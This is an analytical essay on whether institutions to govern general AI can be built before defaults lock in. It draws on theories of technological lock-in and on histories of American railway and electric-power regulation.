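# Can institutions to govern general AI be built in time? What earlier technologies show, and whether it helps to see choices as choices

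## The question, and how a technology becomes hard to change

General AI means AI systems usable across most kinds of mental work, including today's most capable general-purpose models and their successors. An institution is a lasting body or set of rules with recognised authority over a technology, such as a regulator, a treaty, a court doctrine or a standards body. Building one usually takes years, while the technology keeps spreading. A technology is easiest to change when people still know little about it, and becomes harder to change as money, law and daily routine come to depend on it. The question is whether institutions able to govern general AI can be built before the arrangements around it become too hard to change.

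Railways, electric power, radio, aviation, nuclear energy and the internet put earlier societies in a similar position, with very different results. None is a close match for AI, but their histories are the main evidence available. They also bear on a second question, which is whether institutions come sooner, or turn out better, when people notice that something that looks inevitable is still a choice.

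A default is the technical or social arrangement that holds unless someone acts to change it. One example is the side of the road people drive on. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers have no preference for left or right. At first they drive on both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because of a dog running into the road or the position of a traffic light. Other drivers follow, and soon everyone keeps to that side, even if it isn't the better one. After that, paying a few drivers to switch would achieve nothing, since a driver who switches alone has an accident.

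Such a default can still be changed if someone can get everybody to switch together. Sweden did this in 1967, when all its traffic moved from the left to the right on one September morning. Voters had rejected the idea in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963. Lock-in is the state in which changing a default would take more expense and disruption than those able to change it will accept, so it comes in degrees. The window is the period in which they can still change the default with an acceptable amount of both.

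Technical defaults are standards, architectures and installed equipment, while social defaults are patterns of ownership, business models, habits and legal exemptions. The distinction is useful because different people can change each kind. An engineering committee can revise a standard, for example, but it can't repeal an exemption from liability. In practice the two kinds become linked. Driving on the right is a habit and a law, but bus doors and junctions are also designed around it, so a country that wants to switch sides has to pay to change them too.

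### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The philosopher Marvin Croy reconstructs the argument from two conditions in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

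His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars quite easily, but it could not have foreseen air pollution, leaded petrol or what driving would do to social life. By 1980 these effects were well known, but hardly anyone could do much about them.

More research in 1908 would probably not have solved this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a young technology is still changing shape, and its effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up. Smog comes from very large numbers of cars, so in 1908 there was none to study. But changing a technology late is expensive, because technologies come to depend on one another and altering one means altering many.

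Collingridge thought that attempts to forecast better would fail, so he looked for ways to keep technologies controllable. He thought people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, collect the practical advice that follows from this. The advice is to keep several technical options open and, where the cost of a later correction is unknown, to choose the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if it turns out badly. It also includes four warning signs, which are long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these in high-rise housing, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

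He also described how planners can persuade themselves to build an inflexible system, through what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume high growth in demand to be safe, and build large central power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because supply is plentiful, so the forecast looks correct, even though the building programme itself caused much of the growth. This makes smaller-scale generation and energy saving seem like riskier investments.

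Croy objects that correctability costs money. Small, flexible units give up economies of scale, and monitoring for errors is an added expense. To decide how much to spend, a developer needs some idea of how bad the errors will be, which is the forecast Collingridge had ruled out. If no one in 1908 could anticipate air pollution from petrol cars, no one could budget for measuring it either. Croy adds that ignorance is seldom total. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990, for example, could foresee far more than anyone assessing the petrol car in 1908. He concludes that some of the options under development should always be correctable, but not all of them need to be.

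Croy's objection seems right against the strong version of the remedy, but it weakens the list of warning signs less. A planner can see that a project needs ten years and a dedicated infrastructure without knowing what will go wrong with it. A gap in Collingridge's theory matters more for governance. He explained what good decisions look like but only began to explain what institutions would make them. As Genus and Stirling point out, he wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in decisions but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail against those with more power.

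### Early latitude and later momentum

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people have by far the most freedom to choose when a technique or system is first introduced. Choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes". He compared technical innovations to the founding of a political order, an idea close to what the sociologist Paul Starr calls constitutive choices.

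Winner's best-documented example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who had claimed that this was a plot. Land-grant universities had tended to favour the interests of large farm businesses for decades, and they produced a machine that fitted those interests.

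Some of Winner's own examples count against the strongest reading of his claim, though. He reports that adding electronic sorters to the harvester later shifted wealth and power in California farming again, so an important choice remained after the basic machine was in use. He also describes how disabled Americans organised in the 1970s and got designers to rework buses, buildings and pavements that had shut them out for generations, so even defaults set in concrete could be changed. It seems more accurate to say that changing course gets harder and that fewer people can do it.

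Winner also noted that the people present when early choices are made differ in power and in awareness of what is at stake. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined this in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, which she chose because Winner's argument gives a reason to study early deliberation. Across six hearings, 21 people testified, and they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. So while a technology is still easy to change, a fairly narrow group can be the one that mostly explains what the options are.

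In his 1983 history of electric power, the historian of technology Thomas Hughes studied large technical systems, which are networks of machines, firms, laws and skills that work only together. After the early choices, such a system becomes harder to change as investment, skills and interests gather around it. Hughes called this growing resistance technological momentum. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a commentary on the book, he thought a system's course depends on social pressures together with what the science and the materials allow. He did not think that inventors alone determine that course, or that a system develops on its own.

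This places momentum between the older theories of technological determinism, which holds that technology shapes society, and social constructivism, which holds that society shapes technology. According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the book containing his later essay on momentum, Hughes thought constructivism best explains young systems and determinism best explains mature ones.

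The career of Elmer Sperry, an American inventor whose biography Hughes wrote, shows two of the mechanisms. The first is past investment. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes recalls that Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he repeatedly had to set up a business as well as invent the device. The second is interdependence. When shipbuilders switched to iron hulls and electric motors, the new magnetic fields disturbed the compass, and longer gun ranges magnified the resulting errors. Navies then had to make a further change that nobody had planned, adopting Sperry's gyrocompass, which works without magnetism.

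Momentum is still a metaphor with no unit of measurement. If a historian infers it from a system's failure to change, using it to explain that failure is circular. The metaphor can also make mature systems seem beyond anyone's control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this complaint about recent scenarios of gradual catastrophe from AI, which include feedback that speeds the trend up but leave out the conflict and organised opposition that could slow or redirect it. He borrows an image from Alex Roland, who wrote *War and Technology*: a new technology opens a door, and people still decide whether to walk through it. Economics offers a more exact account of how resistance to change builds up.

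### Increasing returns in Arthur's model

An option has increasing returns, in the sense that matters here, when each new user makes it more attractive to the next. This can happen in several ways. Engineers improve a design as they gain experience with it. A standard becomes more useful as others adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, uses the example of track gauge. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects to have the same one.

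Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, built the standard model, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. Two options, A and B, compete. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks whichever option pays more at that moment. There are two types of adopter. Type R has a natural preference for A, and type S has a natural preference for B. If nA and nB count the earlier adopters of each option, then type R gets

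a + r·nA from option A, and b + r·nB from option B,

where a is larger than b, and r measures how much each earlier adopter adds. Take a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1. With no earlier adopters, an R arrival gets 10 from A and 8 from B and chooses A. But every person by whom B leads is worth 0.1, so a lead of 20 wipes out the difference of 2. Once B leads by more than 20 adopters, R arrivals abandon A. S arrivals preferred B anyway. From then on everybody chooses B, each choice widens the gap, and nothing inside the model can close it again. In general the threshold is (a − b)/r: weak preferences or strong returns bring it closer.

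Suppose that S adopters are the mirror image of R adopters, that both types are equally likely to arrive, and that a tie goes to the natural preference. The lead then moves up or down by one at random until it reaches 21 on either side. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix in a journal of social simulation, points out that this is the gambler's ruin problem, so the odds are easy to calculate. From an even start, each option has a 50% chance of winning everything. If B is 7 ahead, its chance is already two in three. The contest lasts for 441 adopters (21 squared) on average. If r doubles to 0.2, the average falls to 121.

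In the same example, the timing of a correction matters a great deal. Suppose a government prefers A and offers a bonus to each R adopter who picks it. At the start, R adopters would have chosen A without a bonus. Once B leads by 21, a bonus of just over 0.1 is enough to restore that choice, but the bonus has to exceed 8 at a lead of 100 and 98 at a lead of 1,000. This is what Arthur meant when he wrote that marginal policies, such as a small tax or subsidy, can't always shift the outcome. Lock-in here is gradual, because change never becomes impossible but requires a larger bonus as B's lead grows.

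Sensible individual choices can also add up to a poor collective result. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and technology A is worth 10 to a new user plus 0.1 for each earlier user of A, while B is worth 8 plus 0.2 for each earlier user of B. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after. By the hundredth user, A is worth about 20, but B would have been worth about 28 if everyone had chosen it instead. No individual choice was a mistake, because nobody could have gained by being the first to use B.

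### Is costly lock-in common?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, both economists, doubt that this happens often. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they went back to the most famous supposed example, the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, which was said to have kept out a much faster layout by August Dvorak. They found the evidence for Dvorak's layout thin. Some of it came from US Navy tests in which Dvorak himself seems to have had a hand, and a more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They were similarly unimpressed by the story that VHS video recorders beat a superior rival, Betamax, because VHS tapes ran longer and buyers cared about that. (The technical appendix on Arthur's model still gives QWERTY and VHS as inferior winners, so the examples have outlived the criticism.)

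*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) sets out Liebowitz and Margolis's general argument. Early accidents often settle an outcome that is no worse than the alternatives, such as which side of the road people drive on. Sometimes they settle one that people later regret, although nobody at the time had the information to choose better. Neither is a market failure, which would require that people could have known about the better option and reached it at a worthwhile cost, but still ended up with the worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that such cases are rare, because a known and avoidable loss is also an opportunity for profit. The owner of the better technology can sell it cheaply to early users, large buyers can agree among themselves to adopt it, and someone can make an adapter.

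Arthur's model leaves all this out. It assumes that technologies are open to everyone and nobody can price them strategically, and that adopters can't wait and don't look ahead. Arthur said he made these assumptions to keep the analysis simple. However, relaxing them does not always prevent lock-in. In the published version, Arthur adds that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse, presumably because people rush to the expected winner.

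The economic historian Paul David, who had made the keyboard example famous, replied that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, and that whether its result is inefficient is a separate question to investigate case by case. He also thought the critics had defined the harmful kind so narrowly that hardly anything could qualify. This second objection has some force, because if people who know about a loss and can correct it would already have done so, the definition itself excludes almost every case.

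The objection applies less to the governance of technology than it first appears. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count an outcome as a failure if people regret it but could not have foreseen it, and such outcomes are the problem Collingridge describes. The remedies Liebowitz and Margolis propose also depend on profit, so they work best when the people harmed by a bad default are its customers. The maker of a cleaner engine earns nothing from people who breathe the exhaust of other people's cars. The objection does establish a burden of proof. A default's lasting a century doesn't show that it was bad, and a historian who calls it bad ought to name an alternative that was available at the time and give evidence that it would have done better.

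The political scientist Paul Pierson extended the argument from markets to political institutions in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He expected increasing returns to be at least as strong there. Political action usually succeeds only if many others join in, so people back what they expect others to back. Laws and agencies accumulate and refer to one another. Whoever gains authority can use it to change the rules in their favour. Voters often can't tell which policy caused which result, so mistakes are hard to recognise. The correcting forces are also weaker than in markets. A badly designed agency rarely faces a competitor, elected politicians focus on the next election, and constitutions are designed to make existing rules hard to overturn.

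Pierson's argument implies that social defaults, such as a legal exemption or a form of ownership, may become hard to change as fast as technical ones, because their beneficiaries acquire the means to defend them. The same applies to governing institutions. A regulator set up early is hard to remove, which is good if it is well designed. If it is poorly designed, or if the industry wrote its mandate, it becomes another default that somebody will have to change.

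### What it means to be in time

Comparing technologies as different as railways and radio requires a common measure. Four dates will serve for each:

- first public use;
- the setting of the main default, when the arrangement that later prevailed became the one that others had to displace;
- the first dedicated institution;
- the first institution with power to change that default.

The difference between the last two is easy to overlook. A government can found a commission that collects reports and gives advice for decades while the default it was meant to address stays the same. Regulatory lag, the time between a technology's public use and the first binding rules for it, has the same weakness as a measure, because those rules may come quickly but concern something other than the default.

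An institution is in time if

time to notice the problem + time to build the institution + time to make it effective < length of the window,

with everything counted from first public use. Collingridge's two difficulties sit on opposite sides of this inequality. Ignorance lengthens the noticing, and entrenchment ends the window. His remedy works on the right-hand side, since a technology that stays correctable keeps its window open for longer.

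The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, describes two pressures that fit the same scheme. Citizens absorb new tools quickly and then expect better ones, which leaves less time to act before a technology becomes hard to change. Governments have also grown more dysfunctional and adapt slowly, so institutions take longer to build. Thierer favors light regulation and is suspicious of early controls, but the point about speed doesn't depend on his politics.

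In an invented example, a society needs ten years to notice a problem, four to build an institution and six to make it effective, but the window lasts only fifteen. The institution becomes effective five years too late. If people had noticed the problem within four years, it would have been effective with a year to spare. But if building and enforcement alone take sixteen years, even noticing the problem immediately is not enough. Seeing a choice as a choice helps people notice the problem sooner, and may speed up some of the building if it creates political will. It does not shorten the time needed to hire staff, secure money and legal powers, and resolve court challenges. A society that already has a suitable institution saves more time than one that only notices problems quickly.

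How many years the window lasts also depends on how fast people adopt the technology. In Arthur's example, the contest lasts 441 adopters on average. At ten adopters a month, that is more than three and a half years, and at a thousand a month, it is about two weeks. The market is equally sticky in both cases, but a legislature would have time to hold a hearing only in the slower one.

Applying the condition to real cases takes judgement. Most technologies have several defaults, each with its own window, and historians can disagree about which was the main one. Nobody can observe the end of a window directly. We have to infer it from how hard a change proved when somebody attempted it, or from the failure of serious attempts, and both kinds of evidence appear late. An early date is not a success in itself, because acting before much is known risks locking in the wrong rule, as economists who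 study the timing of regulation stress. The fourth date is the most informative, but it has to be read together with what the institution did to the default once it had the power.

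## American railways: commissions that came decades after the track

The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad began carrying paying passengers in 1830, before Americans had settled who would own railways or set their prices. Pennsylvania and Michigan built their own lines, but both states gradually sold them after the debt crisis of the early 1840s. By the late 1850s most railways belonged to private companies that decided what to charge. The common law required a carrier's charges to be reasonable, but a customer who thought them unreasonable had to sue.

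The main default in this case was that railways set their own rates, which hurt some places much more than others. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) explain in *American Constitutionalism* that railways competed fiercely on long routes but often had a monopoly on the short branches that fed them. Farmers and small merchants on the branches therefore often paid more per mile than shippers in big cities.

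### State commissions

A few New England states had small railway boards before the Civil War, mostly to inspect the lines. Massachusetts founded a more influential one in 1869, guided by Charles Francis Adams Jr. Railways were expensive to build, and Adams argued that price controls would make them more valuable to the economy by increasing their use (Jamison 2009, *Liberalization and Regulation of Telecoms, Electricity, and Gas in the United States*). But his board could not impose such controls. It investigated, published its findings, and relied on publicity to change how companies behaved. Even under the state's 1882 statute, it could fix rates only for carrying milk.

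Midwestern farmers wanted more than publicity. Illinois passed laws against unfair railway rates in 1871 and 1873, and its commission set a schedule of maximum charges for each company. Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin also passed rate laws. The companies argued that no state could tell a private business what to charge. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about what Chicago grain warehouses could charge. It held that a state may regulate a private business in which the public has an interest, and it applied the same reasoning to railways. It also suggested that states could act until Congress did, even if their rules indirectly affected trade beyond their borders.

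Nine years later, in October 1886, the U.S. Supreme Court took much of this power away in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*. A railway had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer. Illinois law banned charging more for the shorter trip. The court held that the whole journey to New York, including the part inside Illinois, was interstate commerce, so only Congress could regulate it. States could still regulate rates for trips that began and ended inside their borders, but nobody now regulated rates for other trips, because Congress had passed no law.

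### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress passed the *Interstate Commerce Act* in February 1887, a little over three months after the *Wabash* decision. It was already preparing before the decision; a Senate committee under Shelby Cullom had published a report on the subject in January 1886. The Act required "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret discounts, and banned charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same line in similar conditions. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal example of the now familiar independent regulatory commission, a permanent agency that oversees one field and that the government of the day cannot easily direct.

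The Act contained most of the safeguards that later commissions copied. The president appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent, for staggered six-year terms, and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than three could come from one party, and none could own railway shares or work for a railway. The commissioners could summon witnesses, demand documents and require annual accounts. The Commission was not fully independent at first, because the Secretary of the Interior had to approve its staffing and expenses.

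The Commission had much weaker powers than its design suggested. If a railway ignored an order, the Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it. The court could re-examine the facts, so railways could withhold evidence from the Commission and present it to the judge. The Commission could find a rate unreasonable, but Congress had not stated in the Act who would set the new rate.

That silence was decisive in a case about freight to the South. Merchants in Chicago and Cincinnati complained that the railways favoured competitors in the East. Knoxville was 763 miles from New York and 560 from Chicago by the railways' adjusted mileage, but shipping a hundred pounds there cost 100 cents from New York and 116 from Chicago. In 1894 the Commission ordered more than twenty railway and steamship companies to lower their rates. The rate from Cincinnati to Knoxville, for instance, was to fall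 from 76 cents to 53. The companies ignored the order, so the Commission sued.

The Commission lost *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* in the U.S. Supreme Court in May 1897. Its lawyers had warned that telling a railway to be reasonable, without naming a reasonable rate, would amount to "a moral lecture". The court held that judging whether a past rate was reasonable is a judicial act, while prescribing a future rate is a legislative one. Congress could give an agency the power to prescribe rates, but only in clear words. The court quoted laws from eleven states, including Illinois, to show that legislators knew how to grant that power. The 1887 Act contained no such wording, and it let companies raise their own rates on ten days' notice.

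In November 1897 the court repeated the point in *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co.* It also weakened the ban on charging more for shorter trips than for longer ones, by allowing railways to use competition as an excuse. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the Commission no longer had authority to do anything effective. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry on the two rulings, the Commission won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906.

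The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Commission express power to set a maximum rate after a complaint. The Commission's orders now took effect unless a court stopped them, so the burden of going to court fell on the railway.

For the first ten of the nineteen years between the two Acts, nobody knew for certain what power Congress had granted. The commissioners wrote in July 1887 that they had no general power to make rates, but later claimed they could correct rates they had found unreasonable, and the question was not settled until 1897. The next nine years went to a political fight over whether Congress would state plainly the power it had left vague. The railways opposed it, and Congress acted only after President Theodore Roosevelt made rate control a priority following his election in 1904. A vague law was probably easier to pass in 1887, but it moved the main dispute into the courts, where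 the railways could tolerate delay.

### Who wanted the 1887 Act?

On the traditional reading, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 to protect the public. The National Archives page *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes the law as largely a response to decades of public demand for regulation. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railways had welcomed federal regulation. They had repeatedly agreed to keep prices up and then undercut one another, and in his account a federal agency could stop the price-cutting when they could not.

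Parts of the Act fit Kolko's reading well. Companies had to publish their rates and could not charge less. This protected small shippers from secret deals that favoured large ones, but it also helps to hold a price cartel together, because members usually cheat by offering secret discounts. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, cites research suggesting that the Act did little in its early years and may have helped railways to stabilise their prices.

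Other parts fit it badly. Railway cartels of the time typically relied on pooling, dividing the traffic or revenue on a route in fixed shares so that nobody gained much by cutting prices. The Act made pooling illegal and counted each day of it as a separate offence. A railway lobby that controlled the text is unlikely to have asked for this. Edward Purcell, one of Kolko's critics, pointed out that merchants and other business groups also pressed for regulation, each for its own reasons. Another critic, Albro Martin, argued that after 1906 the Commission refused the railways rate increases that they badly needed. An agency under their control would probably have granted them. The companies also spent three years in court resisting the order of 1894.

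The Act looks like a compromise between groups that wanted different things. Railways benefited from some of it, but that doesn't show that they wrote it. Kolko's argument is more convincing for the years before 1906, when the Commission could do railways little harm, than for the years after.

### The gauge change of 1886

The pooling ban hit cartels such as the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which included nearly all the major carriers in the South. A year earlier, its members had abandoned the South's default track gauge, which had divided the American network for decades.

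The default was the gauge, the distance between the rails. *One Gauge*, an article in *Invention & Technology*, explains that the builders of the first lines wanted to serve one city and the country around it and did not imagine a national system, so they each chose their own gauge. By the early 1880s, almost all American track outside the South had converged on 4 feet 8.5 inches, while most Southern track was 5 feet wide.

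Where the two networks met, workers used steam hoists to lift each car and swap its wheels. The mismatched undercarriages damaged the track and could make cars tip over on curves. One company that connected Cincinnati with the South spent $32,365 on these swaps in 1884, about three and a half times its net income.

A railway that changed its gauge alone would often have gained little. If a line on the border converted, the break in gauge moved to the far end of that line, and goods bound further south still had to stop there. If a line in the interior converted, it added a second break. Two large lines between the Midwest and the South converted alone in 1881 and 1885, but most companies did better to wait for their neighbours. The cartel gave them a place to agree, and in July 1885 its members decided to convert. In February 1886 they fixed the date. Trains stopped on the evening of 30 May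 1886, and over the next 36 hours crews moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for the same cars to run on both.

Gross measured the effect of this using the cartel's records, which gave annual figures for 52 routes from four northern ports to thirteen southern destinations, from 1883–84 to 1889–90. He compared goods that went all the way by rail with goods that went partly by steamship, since ships bypassed the old breaks. He also compared short routes with long ones, because a fixed cost at the border is a larger share of the cost of a short trip. On the shortest quarter of the routes, the railways' share of the traffic rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter it fell from 23% to 19%, which could be due to chance.

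But total shipments did not grow faster on the short routes, and the cartel did not lower its prices. Over the following year, prices changed on only two of the 36 routes with price records, and both rose slightly. The railways seem to have kept most of the gain. Shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the largest Southern railway, rose by 17 percentage points more than Gross's model of the market predicted over the two months around the change.

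The steamships lost customers to the railways, so they aren't a clean comparison group. Gross therefore also analysed market shares and found similar results. His data cover only four years after the conversion, and total trade may have taken longer to respond.

Gross then built a model to explain why the cartel mattered, in which competing lines convert together only if they collude. The cartel helped the railways coordinate, and it also kept them from competing on price, which would have forced them to pass their savings on to customers and left nothing to pay for the conversion. Gross allows that the South might have converted eventually without a cartel, though perhaps later and in stages.

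Lock-in was therefore reversible without a regulator when a few owners could agree on a date and keep the proceeds. The conversion also strengthened the dominant gauge, which was not necessarily the best one. Gross reports that experts tend to prefer a wider gauge, but by 1886 any railway that chose one would have cut itself off from most of the country.

### Couplers and brakes

No such agreement made freight trains safe. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them, guided an iron link into a socket as the cars came together, and dropped in a pin. Coupling cars this way killed hundreds of workers and maimed thousands every year. George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869, and Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked by itself in 1873. Railways soon fitted air brakes to passenger trains, but in the 1880s brakemen on most freight trains still ran along the roofs to turn brake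 wheels by hand.

Both inventions had increasing returns. An automatic coupler is most useful when the next car has a matching one, and an air brake works only if every car between it and the engine carries the air pipe. Freight cars travelled all over the country on other companies' lines, so a regional agreement like the one on gauge would not have been enough. But coordination was only part of the difficulty. Many cars still had links and pins six years after an association of railway car builders adopted Janney's type as its standard in 1887.

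The larger difference was that breaks in gauge cost the railways money every day. Workers bore most of the losses from injuries, because courts usually held that a man who took a dangerous job had accepted its risks.

Congress changed this with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required automatic couplers on all cars in interstate traffic and enough air brakes for the engineer to control the train. A worker injured by an unlawful car no longer counted as having accepted the risk. The deadline was 1898, and the Interstate Commerce Commission extended it to 1900. Some railways had begun to convert before the Act, so it probably sped up and completed the change. Coupling accidents fell sharply as the equipment spread.

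Although the Commission could not set rates, it contributed to this by collecting national figures on railway accidents, which reformers used in their campaign. So an agency without power over the main default could still help people notice a different problem, which Congress could address with a short, specific law.

### The four dates

For railway rates, the four dates are:

- first public use: 1830;
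- the setting of the main default, private companies fixing their own rates: by the late 1850s;
- the first dedicated institution: 1869, counting the Massachusetts commission as the first of real influence, or 1887 at the national level;
- the first institution with power to change the default: the early 1870s in Illinois, for traffic within the state, and 1906 for traffic between states.

Farmers were complaining loudly about the railways by 1870, but it took another 36 years to get a national regulator with power over rates. Most of that time was spent settling which level of government was responsible and what its agency could do.

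It was not too late to regulate the railways in 1906, because rates are much easier to change than track. Regulation did little for shippers who had overpaid for a generation, but it could still change how rates were set. The Commission then became hard to remove. Congress freed most railway rates from control in 1980 but did not abolish the Commission until the end of 1995. By then, regulation by commission had spread to many other industries, beginning with electricity.

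## American electric power: regulation the industry asked for

Electric companies began lighting streets and a few buildings in American cities in 1879. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York in 1882 and sold current for incandescent lamps to nearby customers. Stations like this produced direct current, which could travel only about a mile, so a large city needed many of them.

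To run wires along the streets, a company needed a franchise, a contract in which the city gave permission on stated terms. Councils often gave franchises to several companies for the same area. The free-market writer Robert Bradley, in *The Origins of Political Electricity* (1996), reports that some 45 firms had the legal right to supply Chicago in 1907. The system invited corruption, because a franchise was valuable even to people who never meant to generate electricity. In Chicago, one group set up a dummy company in the hope that an established supplier would pay to be rid of it.

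### An open field

In 1900 nobody had settled who would supply electricity or on what scale. Private central stations, which served a whole district from one plant, were only one option. Cities and towns ran 728 plants in 1900 and 1,534 in 1910. Most were in small towns, so in 1907 they made up 27% of the plants that served the public but made only 8% of sales.

Electric railways, including tram lines, produced 47% of the current that the federal census counted in 1902, and 45% in 1907. They used most of it themselves, but 177 of them were selling power by 1907, up from 118 five years earlier. Many factories and apartment buildings also had generators, and some sold their spare current to the neighbours. By another count, plants that people had built mainly for their own use produced about 58% of the country's electricity in both years. (These percentages overlap and have different bases,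 so they don't add up to a whole.)

*Networks and Governance in Trade Associations* (Chung, 1997) describes two more decentralised systems that people had in mind at the time. In one, small generators would each serve a neighbourhood. In the other, companies that only generated and transmitted power would sell it to locally owned distributors.

Central stations had real and growing advantages, however. In the 1890s alternating-current transformers let companies send power much further, and after 1900 steam turbines generated it more cheaply. A large station could also serve customers who needed power at different times, running trams during the day and lamps in the evening, so its generators earned money for more hours. Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, became president of Chicago Edison in 1892 and cut prices to attract as many kinds of customer as he could. His price fell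 from 20 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897, long before Illinois had a commission to regulate his company.

Large stations would probably have won most of the market under almost any rules. But the rules could still determine who owned the stations, who set their prices, and whether smaller producers could sell to the same customers.

### Insull's bargain

On 7 June 1898 Insull, president of the National Electric Light Association, a trade body, asked its member companies to support public control of their prices. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence* reprints the central sentences of his speech.

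Insull's argument started from the cost of capital. A power company has to raise a lot of money before it sells anything. If a rival can get a franchise for the same streets, investors demand a higher return for the added risk. Insull thought the rivals would eventually merge anyway, leaving one company with duplicate equipment and expensive debts. He therefore wanted the government to give one company exclusive control of each territory. To protect customers, a public body would set that company's prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. Investors would accept a lower return because their money was safer, and prices would come down.

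This could appeal to customers because a company that pays less interest can charge less. Suppose a company has borrowed $1 million and sells 2 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 8% interest, the loan costs it $80,000 a year, or 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 5%, it costs 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the company's other costs come to 3 cents, it can cut its price from 7 cents to 5.5 and still cover its costs.

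Regulators later expressed the idea as a formula:

allowed revenue = operating expenses + (rate of return × value of the plant).

The last term matters a great deal. At a 6% return, a company that persuades the regulator to value its plant $100,000 too high collects an extra $6,000 from its customers every year.

Insull presented his plan as a middle way between "municipal socialism" and "acute competition". He said that if regulation failed, he would rather have city ownership than competing franchises. Most of his colleagues thought the plan too radical and preferred to go on dealing with city councils. The spread of city-owned plants changed their minds. In 1907, nine years after Insull proposed the plan, a committee under him warned the Association that the public would demand city ownership unless regulation replaced competition. The members adopted the committee's report, accepting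 regulation as the lesser evil.

### The National Civic Federation study

The plan gained support outside the industry through the National Civic Federation, which was founded in 1900 and included business leaders, trade unionists, academics and public officials. In 1905 the federation began studying utilities in the United States and Britain, and in 1907 it published the results in three volumes as *Municipal and Private Operation of Public Utilities*.

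The study looked balanced because supporters of city ownership sat on the investigating committee alongside company executives. Of its 21 members, 19 agreed that utilities, whether public or private, worked best as legal monopolies under regulation. Twenty agreed that cities should be able to take companies over. But they could not agree on whether public or private owners did better, so each side wrote its own conclusion.

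The evidence was lopsided too. According to John Commons, an economist who worked on the study, city plants gave the investigators detailed accounts, while the private companies refused to let them value their property or examine their books. In 1907 the public learned that a trustee of the company that owned New York Edison had given $15,000 towards the cost of the study. The Federation's president then admitted that most of the money had come from tram and lighting companies.

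The Federation nevertheless promoted the study as a case for regulated private monopolies. Beder argues in *National Civic Federation (NCF)* that the private electricity companies used the Federation to get state regulation because they preferred it to public ownership. The sociologists Granovetter and McGuire (1998) argue more broadly in *The making of an industry* that networks of executives shaped the industry's form, so efficiency alone does not explain it. The Federation's study fits their argument. As its title indicates, it compared two kinds of utility owner, which left little room to ask whether a customer might do better with a generator in the basement or power from the factory next door.

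McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, views Insull more kindly, as a realist with an outstanding record of public service who shocked his contemporaries by insisting that monopoly required public control. That view can be right even if the study was slanted. Insull seems to have believed his argument, and it also suited his company.

### The state commissions

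Sources disagree about which state first regulated electric power. Public Utilities Fortnightly credits Wisconsin, in July 1907. But Massachusetts had created a gas commission in 1885 and extended its authority to electricity in 1887, and New York had set up a commission for both in 1905. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as regulation. Bradley follows a 1937 survey that classed the Massachusetts commission as strong, while Troesken's *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (1994) describes its powers as limited.

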